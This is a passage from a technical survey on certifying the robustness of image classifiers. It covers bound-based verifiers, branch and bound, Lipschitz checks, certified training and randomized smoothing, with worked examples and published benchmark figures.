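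More computationally intensive optimisation can give tighter bounds. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) describes verifiers based on semidefinite programming (SDP), which capture relations between nodes that separate linear bounds on each node miss. The computation they require makes them hard to use on deep networks.

### Branch and bound

At $\varepsilon = 0.45$ the linear bound on the example is −0.1, although the true minimum is +0.1. Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the ball into cases and bounding the margin in each. The natural place to split is the ReLU whose input can have either sign:

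- If $a - b \ge 0$, the margin is $2b$. Since $b$ is at least 0.05, the margin is at least 0.1.
- If $a - b \le 0$, the subtracted node is zero and the margin is $a + b$, which is at least 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.6.

Every input in the ball falls under one of these cases, so the certificate holds. At $\varepsilon = 0.55$, the minimum in the case $a - b \ge 0$ is −0.1, at the point (1, −0.05). Running the network there gives 0.95 − 1.05 = −0.1, which confirms that the point is a counterexample.

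The bound of 0.6 is itself loose, because the point (0.55, 0.05) doesn't satisfy $a - b \le 0$. A verifier can use the condition by adding a multiple of it to the margin. For any $\beta \ge 0$,

$$a + b \ge a + b + \beta(a - b),$$

and with $\beta = 1$ the right-hand side is $2a$, which is at least 1.1. This is the idea behind the β in αβ-CROWN. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, reproduce its developers' description. The program combines optimised linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and it adds further constraints that tighten the bounds. For smaller networks it can also call a mixed-integer solver, which represents the on or off state of each ReLU as a variable equal to 0 or 1.

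One split was enough here because only one ReLU was undecided. With 50 undecided ReLUs there are up to $2^{50}$ cases, about a quadrillion. A good bound lets the verifier skip most of them, since a positive bound after three splits settles all the cases that further splits would have created. A tighter relaxation can therefore shorten the search even though each bound takes longer to compute.

### NP-completeness and timeouts

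No known method avoids this growth on every network. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. The problem is this hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle.

The puzzle, called 3-SAT, has a list of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Nobody knows a method that answers it quickly for every list. A compact way to turn it into a robustness question is this:

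1. Give each variable an input $x_i$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false.
2. For each clause, add a term like $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - (1 - x_2) - x_3)$. At whole values it is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds.
3. For each variable, add $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)$. This is zero when $x_i$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so a half-true variable cannot pass as a solution.
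4. Let the margin be the sum of all these terms.

The margin is zero exactly where the inputs solve the 3-SAT puzzle, and positive everywhere else. The allowed inputs form an L-infinity ball of radius 0.5 around the point whose coordinates are all 0.5. If a tie counts as a failure, the network is robust on that ball exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A complete verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

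This explains why the problem is NP-hard. NP-completeness also requires that a correct guess be easy to check. Once we guess which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network is linear, and linear programming can find a counterexample with that pattern or rule one out. The problem is hard because there are so many possible guesses.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and many real queries finish in seconds. The user sets a time limit and stops any query that exceeds it. A timeout leaves the property neither proved nor refuted, and a different verifier or more time might still settle it. The VNN-COMP rules likewise give 0 points for a timeout, compared with 10 for a correct proof or counterexample and a 150-point penalty for a wrong answer.

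Longer time limits often add little. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, cut the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image and obtained the same comparison between training methods. Total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for one method and from 1,585 to 227 hours for another. This supports short limits for ranking training methods, but someone who needs a certificate for one particular input may still have reason to wait longer.

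### The Lipschitz margin check

This method divides the margin by a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how much the margin can fall per unit of distance. The check takes one run of the network and one division, so the hard part is finding a good $L$.

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives an upper bound on the network's constant with little computation. In L-infinity, the constant of a linear layer is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, which is 1 + 1 = 2 for the example's hidden layer. A ReLU has constant 1, and the final subtraction has constant 2. The product is 4, so this method can prove only radii below 0.25.

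The margin's true Lipschitz constant is 2, which would give the exact radius of 0.5. The product is twice as large because it allows for a single input change that lowers $a+b$ and raises $a-b$, both at the full rate. No such change exists, since the first requires $a$ to fall and the second requires it to rise. IBP certifies only half of the exact radius for the same reason.

In L2 the product happens to be exact for this network. The hidden layer stretches changes in every direction by $\sqrt{2}$, so its worst case can coincide with that of the final subtraction, which also has an L2 constant of $\sqrt{2}$. The product is 2, and the certified radius is 0.5, which equals the true L2 distance to the boundary.

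Designers of Lipschitz-bounded networks use this fact. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of any change to its input, so its L2 constant is exactly 1, and a stack of such layers has a constant of at most 1. For such networks, Brau and colleagues give the certified L2 radius as the margin divided by $\sqrt{2}L$, where $L$ is the constant of the whole list of scores. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for the fact that the winning score can fall while its rival rises.

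A large margin means little without a known Lipschitz constant. Around one CIFAR-10 photograph, an ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same photograph.

The constant must be a true upper bound. Brau and colleagues warn that the power method, a common way to estimate a layer's L2 constant, approaches the true value from below. Stopping it early gives a constant that is too small, which makes the radius too large.

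The table gives the lower bound on the example's margin by each method. Branch and bound finds the exact minimum.

| Method | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.45 | ε = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Product of Lipschitz constants | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.6 | 0.35 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Branch and bound | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Only the −0.1 in the bottom right-hand corner refutes robustness. Every other negative number in the table means "unknown", including the three above it.

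### Training a network for a verifier

Ordinary training reduces the loss, a measure of how wrong the scores are, at each training example, while certified training reduces an upper bound on the loss over the whole ball. Developers compute this upper bound from a verifier's lower bounds on the margins. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, IBP training would count the example as an error, since the lower bound on its margin is −0.2, and would change the weights until the intervals were tighter.

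A network with margin $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b)$ suits interval bounds better. It computes almost the same function as the original network around this point, and the two agree exactly wherever $b$ lies between 0 and $a$. Its interval bound is $1 - 2\varepsilon$, so IBP can prove every radius below 0.5.

Adversarial training runs an attack on each training example and trains on the altered input that the attack finds, so its loss is a lower bound on the worst loss in the ball. The resulting networks resist attacks well but are extremely hard to certify. De Palma trained one on CIFAR-10 that kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L-infinity radius of 2/255. Branch and bound, with up to 600 seconds per image, certified 1.2% of the first 500 test images. The true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere between those figures.

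Pure IBP training, by contrast, yields networks that are easy to certify but much less accurate on ordinary images. Oddly, training with tighter relaxations has tended to produce worse networks than training with IBP. De Palma attributes this to the IBP bounds being relatively smooth and continuous, which suits gradient-based training.

Most recent methods combine the two kinds of training. MTL-IBP adds the loss under attack, weighted by $1-\alpha$, to the IBP loss, weighted by $\alpha$. SABR computes the IBP loss on a smaller box placed around an adversarial example. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, also trains the network to match the internal features of an adversarially trained teacher. With a teacher that was certified on 1.2% of the same 500 images, the resulting network was certified on 64.4%, but its ordinary accuracy was lower, at 81.55% compared with the teacher's 88.23%.

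A network trained with a mixed loss usually needs a strong verifier. Kaulen and colleagues list two published results for MTL-IBP at 2/255, both with 80.11% ordinary accuracy. The verified robust accuracy is 51.35% with incomplete verification and 63.24% with complete verification. Because the verifier accounts for this 12-point difference, verified accuracies for two networks are comparable only if the same verifier, with the same time limit, produced both.

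Maleki and Adibi report a sharper mismatch on MNIST. They verified a network trained with one SDP method in L-infinity, using a different SDP method and a looser linear one. The SDP verifier certified 22% of the inputs and the linear one 14%. Running the linear verifier first and the SDP verifier on the remaining inputs certified 36% and cut the time from 156 to 72 minutes.

Since 22 and 14 add up to exactly 36, the figures suggest that the two verifiers certified entirely different inputs, although in theory the tighter one should have certified everything the looser one did. Maleki and Adibi explain that the SDP solver often failed to converge. Combining the verifiers' results is safe because one proof from any sound verifier is enough. Attacks showed that at most 48% of inputs could be certified for this network, so the status of at least 12% remained open.

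### Verified accuracy and network size in 2026

αβ-CROWN won VNN-COMP in July 2026, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT, in a field of thirteen tools. The ranking is a guide to which program to try first, but it doesn't say what share of problems the winner solved. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points however many queries it left open, and the final score adds up all the benchmarks. Breadth therefore counts for a lot, and αβ-CROWN entered every benchmark. A tool further down the list may still be the better choice for a particular network.

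The table below gives the strongest recent L-infinity results for ReLU networks from Kaulen and colleagues and De Palma. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of 64 × 64 photographs. ImageNet64 is the much larger ImageNet collection with its images reduced to the same size.

| Images | L-infinity radius | Verified robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 94.00% | 98.52% | Kaulen and colleagues |
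| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 64.54% | 79.87% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 64.43% (mean of six runs) | 81.59% | De Palma |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 35.44% | 53.35% | Kaulen and colleagues, from earlier work |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 30.67% | 39.75% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| ImageNet64 | 1/255 | 14.12% (mean of six runs) | 28.62% | De Palma |

At a radius of 0.3, the ball around an MNIST image can contain images that people read as a different digit, so the high verified figure does not show that the problem is nearly solved. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the verified figure of 35.44% is less than half the 74% that Bartoldson and colleagues' network reached under attack. De Palma notes that Lipschitz-based networks do better than ReLU networks at this radius, so 35.44% is not the record for all architectures.

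The ReLU results come from small networks, typically with seven layers. The Lipschitz check is the deterministic method that scales to the largest networks. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trains and certifies networks with one to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier Lipschitz-based systems had at most 32 million. Its training procedure updates each weight matrix within the set of orthogonal matrices, so the matrix's Lipschitz constant stays at 1 apart from rounding error.

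Convolutions are the usual way to combine neighbouring pixels, but Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all L2 distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. They therefore replace convolutions with shifts and use the orthogonal matrices for mixing. Attention, the central operation of transformers, is harder to include because it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

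On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues report gains of up to 8% in verified robust accuracy over earlier Lipschitz-based models at an L2 radius of 1. On a 224 × 224 colour image, a certificate at that radius guarantees an L-infinity radius of only 0.66/255. The billion-parameter result shows that the method scales with network size, but it doesn't mean that these networks have certificates against the L-infinity changes in the table.

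### Criticism of the published figures

Kaulen and colleagues argue that the usual way of evaluating certified training misrepresents progress. Researchers tend to publish one configuration per method. Giving more weight to the certified loss generally raises verified accuracy and lowers ordinary accuracy, so a single result partly reflects which of the two the researchers preferred. Kaulen and colleagues propose comparing Pareto fronts instead, where each front is the set of configurations for which neither accuracy can improve without lowering the other.

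These fronts come from three automated searches of 100 trials for each method. Older methods did much better than their published results. For CROWN-IBP, a 2020 method, the highest verified accuracy listed from earlier work on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is 57.11%, from a network with 67.60% ordinary accuracy. Better tuning gave 60.94% verified and 76.33% ordinary accuracy. At 8/255, plain IBP reached 35.35% verified accuracy and the newer MTL-IBP 35.27%, a difference smaller than the variation between training seeds. Some of the reported progress at small radii came from weak baselines, and at 8/255 verified accuracy has hardly improved.

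Kaulen and colleagues also object that researchers commonly choose training settings by looking at the test set, which they call "clearly problematic". They did the same in their main experiments to keep their figures comparable with earlier ones, so their rows in the table share the flaw. When they instead held out a fifth of the training images to choose the settings, the CIFAR-10 test results were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. Part of the drop may come from having fewer images to train on.

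Tuning on the test set inflates the estimated share of new inputs that can be certified. Each individual certificate remains valid, because its proof depends only on the finished network and the input. For a system that certifies inputs as they arrive, a more useful estimate would come from data not used for tuning and a verifier fast enough to run in deployment. Kaulen and colleagues likewise want the field to aim for networks that are quick to verify, rather than use longer time limits to certify a few more images.

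## Certifying with random noise

The verifiers in the previous section follow the input through every layer, which limits the networks they can handle. Randomized smoothing works with a network of any size or design because it uses only the network's outputs. It runs the network on many noisy copies of the input, returns the most common answer, and computes a radius from how often that answer appears. However, the certificate applies to the vote over noisy copies, and it has a small probability of being wrong.

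The original network is the base classifier $f$. The smoothed classifier $g$ is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The noise $\eta$ adds an independent Gaussian random number, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, to each coordinate of $x$. $g(x)$ is the class that $f$ is most likely to return for $x + \eta$.

The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. On a 224 × 224 colour image with $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise has an L2 length of about 194, while the certified radius is usually below 2.

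### From a loose bound to an exact one

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) produced the first certificates of this kind in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. Differential privacy adds randomness to a database query so that changing one record barely changes the distribution of results. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. The privacy guarantee then limits how far each class's average score can move when someone alters the image. If the predicted class's lowest possible average score is still above every other class's highest, the prediction is certified. They applied this method to Inception, a large ImageNet network, when other certified defences worked only on small networks.

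Their bound was valid but loose. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) tightened it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* by using a different measure of how far apart two distributions are. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) then found the exact value in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. For the same two-class classifier, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and a true agreement of 99%, the improved proof raises the radius from about 0.95 with Li and colleagues' formula to 1.16 with Cohen and colleagues'.

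### Why the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p)

Let $p$ be the probability that $f$ returns the top class, A, on a noisy copy of $x$. If $p$ is above 1/2, Cohen and colleagues prove that $g$ returns A at every point closer to $x$ than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.841) = 1$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.977) = 2$.

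The proof looks for the worst base classifier that fits the observed agreement:

1. An attacker moves the input from $x$ to $x + \delta$, so the noisy copies now spread around $x + \delta$. With two classes, $g$ still returns A if $f$ returns A on more than half of them.
2. We know only that $f$ returns A with probability $p$ around $x$. The worst $f$ returns A on points that are common around $x$ but comparatively rare around $x + \delta$.
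3. Those points lie on the side facing away from the attack. The worst $f$ is therefore a linear classifier whose boundary is a flat surface at right angles to $\delta$. To give A a probability of $p$, the boundary must be $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ away from $x$.
4. The attack moves the centre of the noise towards that boundary by $\|\delta\|_2$. The probability of A falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$, which stays above 1/2 as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is less than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

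Only the direction of the attack matters in this argument, so the formula does not include the number of coordinates. The formula also depends on the network only through $p$. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* describes this as the "black-box" property that lets smoothing work with any classifier.

We can check the radius formula on the linear classifier from the first section, where the point (1, 1.5) is 0.8 from the boundary in L2. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the boundary is 1.6 standard deviations away, so 94.5% of noisy copies keep the original class, and $0.5 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.945)$ gives 0.8 again. Smoothing doesn't change the predictions of a two-class linear classifier, and the certified radius equals the exact distance to the boundary.

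For other networks, the true radius of $g$ may be larger than $R$. But for any change longer than $R$, there is some base classifier with the same agreement at $x$ whose smoothed version switches class under that change. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires information about the network beyond the votes.

Salman and colleagues gave a second proof, which *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) includes in the history of these bounds. They showed that $\Phi^{-1}$ of a class's probability changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of L2 distance. Smoothing is therefore a version of the Lipschitz margin check, with $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ as the margin and $1/\sigma$ as the constant.

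With more than two classes, the full formula for the certified radius is $\frac{\sigma}{2}(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B))$, where $p_A$ is the top class's probability and $p_B$ is the runner-up's. The standard algorithm replaces $p_B$ with $1 - p_A$, which keeps the certificate valid but can make the radius much smaller. If the top class has 60% and the runner-up 20%, the radius at $\sigma = 0.5$ is 0.27 by the full formula and 0.13 by the simplified one. If the top class has 45%, the simplified formula certifies nothing, even if every other class has a much lower probability.

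### The sampling algorithm

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network, so the algorithm estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues call their procedure CERTIFY:

1. Run $f$ on a small batch of noisy copies, typically 100, and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run $f$ on a fresh batch of $n$ noisy copies, typically 100,000, and count how many receive the candidate class.
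3. Compute a lower confidence bound $\underline{p}$ on the candidate's probability, with error probability $\alpha$, typically 0.001.
4. If $\underline{p}$ is above 1/2, return the class and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$. Otherwise abstain.

The two batches have to be separate, because choosing the class that did best in a batch and then estimating its probability from the same batch would bias the estimate upward. If the algorithm picks the wrong class from the first batch, that class will usually get less than half the votes in the second, and the algorithm will abstain.

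The confidence bound is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, which *RRISE* (2026) still presents as the standard choice. It is the value of $p$ at which a count at least as high as the observed one has probability exactly $\alpha$. At any smaller $p$, such a count would be less likely.

If 99,000 of $n = 100{,}000$ copies agree, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the lower bound is about 0.989. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.989)$ is about 2.29, the radius is about 1.15. Using the raw 99% would have given 1.16, so the allowance for sampling error reduces the radius only slightly here.

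If all 100,000 agree, the raw estimate is 100%, which would give an infinite radius. The confidence bound prevents this. A class with probability $p$ wins every vote with probability $p^n$, so the bound is the solution of $p^n = \alpha$:

$$\underline{p} = \alpha^{1/n} = 0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993.$$

This gives $\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}) \approx 3.81$ and a radius of about 1.91. No input can receive a larger radius at these settings, even if the base classifier returns A everywhere. More copies raise this ceiling slowly:

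| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius at σ = 0.5, α = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 |

In a graph of certified accuracy against radius, the ceiling appears as a sudden drop to zero. The drop reflects the sample size and $\sigma$, so it doesn't mean the classifier fails at that distance.

Increasing $\sigma$ proportionally raises the largest radius that can be certified, but it makes the noisy copies harder to classify. With $\sigma = 1$ and 84% agreement, the radius is about 1.0, less than the 1.15 from $\sigma = 0.5$ and 99% agreement. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results show the same trade-off. With $\sigma = 0.25$, 49% of test images were correctly classified and certified at an L2 radius of 0.5, and ordinary accuracy was 67%. Certifying a radius of 3 required $\sigma = 1$, which certified 12% of images and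 lowered ordinary accuracy to 44%.

### Sampling error over many certificates

The error probability $\alpha$ applies to one run of CERTIFY. For 500 runs with $\alpha = 0.001$, adding the error probabilities gives an upper bound of 0.5 on the chance that at least one certificate is false. This bound holds however the runs are related. If each run uses independent noise, the bound falls to $1 - 0.999^{500}$, or about 0.39.

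This matters little for a published accuracy, because at most half a false certificate is expected among the 500 runs, which would shift the accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Cohen and colleagues tested 500 ImageNet images at this setting and found the correction to their accuracies negligible. But a bound of 0.39 or 0.5 is too high for someone who needs every certificate in the file to be true.

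The remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error among the runs. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.001/500, or 0.000002, for each run keeps the total below 0.001. In the worked example, this reduces the radius from 1.91 to 1.82 at unanimous agreement and from 1.145 to 1.136 at 99% agreement. A system that certifies inputs as they arrive has no fixed number of runs, so its operator has to choose a period, such as a year, and a total allowed error for that period. With $\alpha = 0.001$ for each run, a million certificates could include up to a thousand false ones on average.

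With $\alpha = 0.001$, running CERTIFY ten times on the same input and keeping the largest radius raises the error bound to 0.01. The share of issued certificates that are false can also be much larger than $\alpha$. If an operator submits 10,000 inputs on which the top two classes are exactly tied, CERTIFY abstains on nearly all of them but may certify about ten, and all ten certificates would be false.

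Hu and colleagues object that smoothing is unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute, even with a false-certificate rate below 0.1%, and that lowering the rate requires many more noisy images. They are right about the first point, since no finite sample brings the error to zero. The second objection is weaker, because lowering $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 0.000001 at the same ceiling takes exactly twice as many images, as the ceiling depends on $\log(\alpha)/n$.

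### What has to run in deployment

The certificate covers $g$, so the deployed system has to add the noise and take the vote. A system that runs $f$ once on the clean image has no certificate from this method, even if the weights are the same. Suppose $f$ returns A everywhere except in a tiny ball around $x$, where it returns B. Almost every noisy copy falls outside that ball, so CERTIFY returns A with a radius of 1.91, but $f$ returns B at $x$ and switches to A as soon as the input leaves the ball.

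The value of $\sigma$ must also be the one used for certification. Changing it produces a different smoothed classifier.

Even with the right noise, the deployed system can disagree with $g$, because it takes a finite vote while $g$ is defined by exact probabilities. Cohen and colleagues provide a second procedure, PREDICT, to control this error. It runs $f$ on $n$ noisy copies of the input and returns the leading class only if its lead over the runner-up is larger than chance would explain. Otherwise it abstains. The probability that it returns a class other than $g(x)$ is at most $\alpha$. With 100 copies, $\alpha = 0.001$ and all the votes going to two classes, PREDICT returns the leading class only if it gets at least 67 votes.

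PREDICT needs far fewer copies than CERTIFY. On ImageNet it took 0.15 seconds per image with 100 copies, while CERTIFY took 110 seconds with 100,000. With $\sigma = 0.25$, PREDICT abstained on 12% of test images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can make PREDICT abstain much more often without leaving the certified ball. The earlier input had 99% agreement and a radius of 1.145. If an attacker moves it by 1.1, A's probability drops to about 54% in the worst case the proof allows. The smoothed classifier still returns A, so the certificate holds. But with 100 copies, PREDICT would abstain about 99.5% of the time, and it would take around 4,000 copies to get an answer nine times out of ten.

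If abstentions are a problem, the operator can certify a smaller radius within which A stays well ahead, as Cohen and colleagues suggest. Requiring A to keep at least 80% of the probability reduces the radius from 1.145 to about 0.72. Anywhere within the smaller radius, a vote over 100 noisy copies gives an answer more than 99% of the time.

### Weak random numbers

The formula assumes that the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a fault halves the spread of the noise but the software still uses the original $\sigma$, the copies agree more often than they should, and the reported radius is twice what the votes support.

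Computers produce this noise with a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes attacks in which someone who can influence the generator secretly replaces the noise distribution. The tampered generator still passed the US standards institute NIST's randomness tests at their default settings. The paper argues that the standards need updating for this kind of use.

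The operator should therefore control where the generator comes from, as with any security-critical component. Checking the mean, spread and tails of the Gaussian numbers would catch a crude error such as the halved spread, but would not rule out a careful attack. Rounding in the noise and the network is a separate problem that belongs with the checks on the deployed system.

### Limits for L-infinity

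Gaussian noise gives an L2 certificate, and converting it to an L-infinity certificate divides the radius by $\sqrt{d}$ for an input with $d$ coordinates. On a 224 × 224 colour image, an L2 radius of 1.16 becomes an L-infinity radius of only 0.76/255.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms, and this turned out to be true for L1. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) used uniform noise, which adds a number between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ to each coordinate, with every value equally likely. The L1 radius is then $\lambda(2p - 1)$, whatever the dimension. They certified 25% of ImageNet images at an L1 radius of 4, compared with 14% for earlier work using Laplace noise. Training the network to give stable answers under noise raised their figure to 39%.

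For L-infinity, three papers from February 2020 showed that a better choice of noise distribution cannot help much in high dimensions. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each coordinate. Their argument uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of the coordinates. An attacker who raises every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ raises the sum by $d\varepsilon$. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, because independent noise values partly cancel. The attacker's shift therefore grows faster with $d$ than the noise does, and the certifiable $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$.

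Their bound is about 2.3/255 for the 224 × 224 image with $\sigma = 0.5$, probabilities of 99% and 1% for the top two classes, and no other information about the network. Independent noise of any shape could therefore improve on the Gaussian result by at most a factor of three.

In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020), Blum, Dick and colleagues drop the assumption of independence and prove that any noise that gives a fixed L-infinity radius for all base classifiers must have variance that grows linearly with $d$ in 99% of the pixels. They conclude that dividing the L2 radius by $\sqrt{d}$ is almost optimal. Yang and colleagues point out that large noise is only indirect evidence of a useless classifier, and prove a limit on certified accuracy itself. Their result holds even if the noise distribution changes from input to input, as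 long as the certificate uses only the label probabilities.

At 99% agreement, an L2 certificate that covers the usual L∞ radius of 8/255 on a 224 × 224 colour image needs noise with $\sigma \approx 5.2$, more than five times the full range from black to white.

Cohen and colleagues note, however, that images with more pixels can tolerate more noise. If someone enlarges a 56 × 56 image to 224 × 224 by repeating each pixel 16 times, averaging each group of 16 cuts the noise to a quarter. The larger image can therefore take four times the $\sigma$ while keeping the same detail visible, and its L2 radius can be four times as large. Since $\sqrt{d}$ is also four times as large, the L-infinity radius stays the same instead of shrinking. The argument holds only to the extent that neighbouring pixels carry the same information.

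All three limits apply to methods that treat the network as a black box. A verifier that uses the weights isn't bound by them, so L-infinity requirements are usually a reason to choose a deterministic method. Noise can also perturb something other than pixel values, such as a rotation angle, and voting over partly masked images can certify against patches.

### Using networks trained on clean images

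The theorem holds for any base classifier, but a classifier that was never trained on heavy noise will seldom give consistent predictions on noisy copies of an image. Cohen and colleagues dealt with this by training on noisy images, an approach that rules out using an existing network as it is.

Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, puts a denoiser, a program that removes noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. Together they form the base classifier $f$, so the proof doesn't change. A poor denoiser reduces the agreement and the radius, but it cannot make the certificate false.

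Carlini and colleagues extended this in 2022 by using a diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to remove noise in many small steps. Their method picks the step that matches noise of level $\sigma$ and estimates the clean image in a single pass. Running all the steps would take longer and let errors build up.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, examined errors in the single estimate. The denoised image equals the original plus the model's error in estimating the noise. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the original and denoised versions grew with $\sigma$, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. They search for the noise that, after denoising, most degrades the classifier's predictions, and train the classifier on the resulting images. They report a new state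 of the art in certified L2 accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The method loses some of the convenience of denoised smoothing because the classifier needs training again.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used a large pretrained classifier with 88.6% ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and tested noise levels from 1 to 2. Taking five votes instead of one raised certified accuracy but unexpectedly lowered accuracy on clean images. The test used 250 images. An accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points with 250 images and over 2 points with the more common 500. Small differences on ImageNet are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another, especially if the methods were tested on different images.

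*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula, by treating the network as roughly linear around the input and calculating how the noise affects the output. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and nearly ten times the speed. The standard algorithm's guarantee needs a lower bound on the true $p$, which a linear approximation does not automatically provide, so a reader should check how the method accounts for the approximation error before relying on its certificate.

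### Smoothing compared with deterministic proof

Cullen and colleagues point out that smoothing changes only what happens before the first layer and after the last, and that the noisy copies can run in parallel. The total computation is still large. At 110 seconds per image, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take one processor about 64 days. Mangal and colleagues note that researchers therefore usually test on 1% of them. The Lipschitz margin check needs only one run per image.

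| | Randomized smoothing | Verifier using bounds or branch and bound | Lipschitz margin check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object certified | The smoothed classifier, defined by exact probabilities under noise | The network itself | The network itself |
| Error | At most α per run, often 0.001, if the noise is correct | None in exact arithmetic | None in exact arithmetic, if the constant is a true upper bound |
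| Norm | L2 with Gaussian noise, L1 with uniform noise, and very small L-infinity radii on large images | Mostly L-infinity | Mostly L2 |
| Cost per certificate | About 100,000 runs of the network | About two runs for IBP, up to minutes or a timeout for branch and bound | One run |
| Scale | Any classifier, including large pretrained ones on full-size ImageNet | Mostly small ReLU networks, typically with seven layers | Up to two billion parameters, with specially designed layers |

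## Comparing the norm ball with what attackers and the world do

How much a norm-ball certificate protects a system depends on what attackers, sensors and weather do to its inputs. To find out, one can list the changes an attacker can make, produce a few inputs altered in those ways, and measure how far they are from the originals.

### What the attacker can submit

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, classify attackers by what they want, what they know about the model, which inputs they can submit, and whether the defender can respond with a new model. The inputs they can submit matter most for a norm ball. These depend on whether the attacker has to start from a given input, and on what a person who looks at the result has to believe. The classification has five cases:

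| What the attacker can submit | Example | Relation to a small norm ball |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation: a given input, altered so that nobody can tell | None found | Contains many of these changes, but misses some |
| Content-preserving perturbation: a given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter | Contains only the mildest changes |
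| Non-suspicious input: anything that looks real to a person | A disguise that gets a banned person past a face-recognition camera while guards look on | No given input to centre it on |
| Content-constrained input: anything that carries a required payload | Spam and malware | No given input to centre it on |
| Unconstrained input: anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition | No given input to centre it on |

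In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need an altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and could not find a convincing example. A less noticeable change often helps, but most attackers would accept a noticeable one if it worked.

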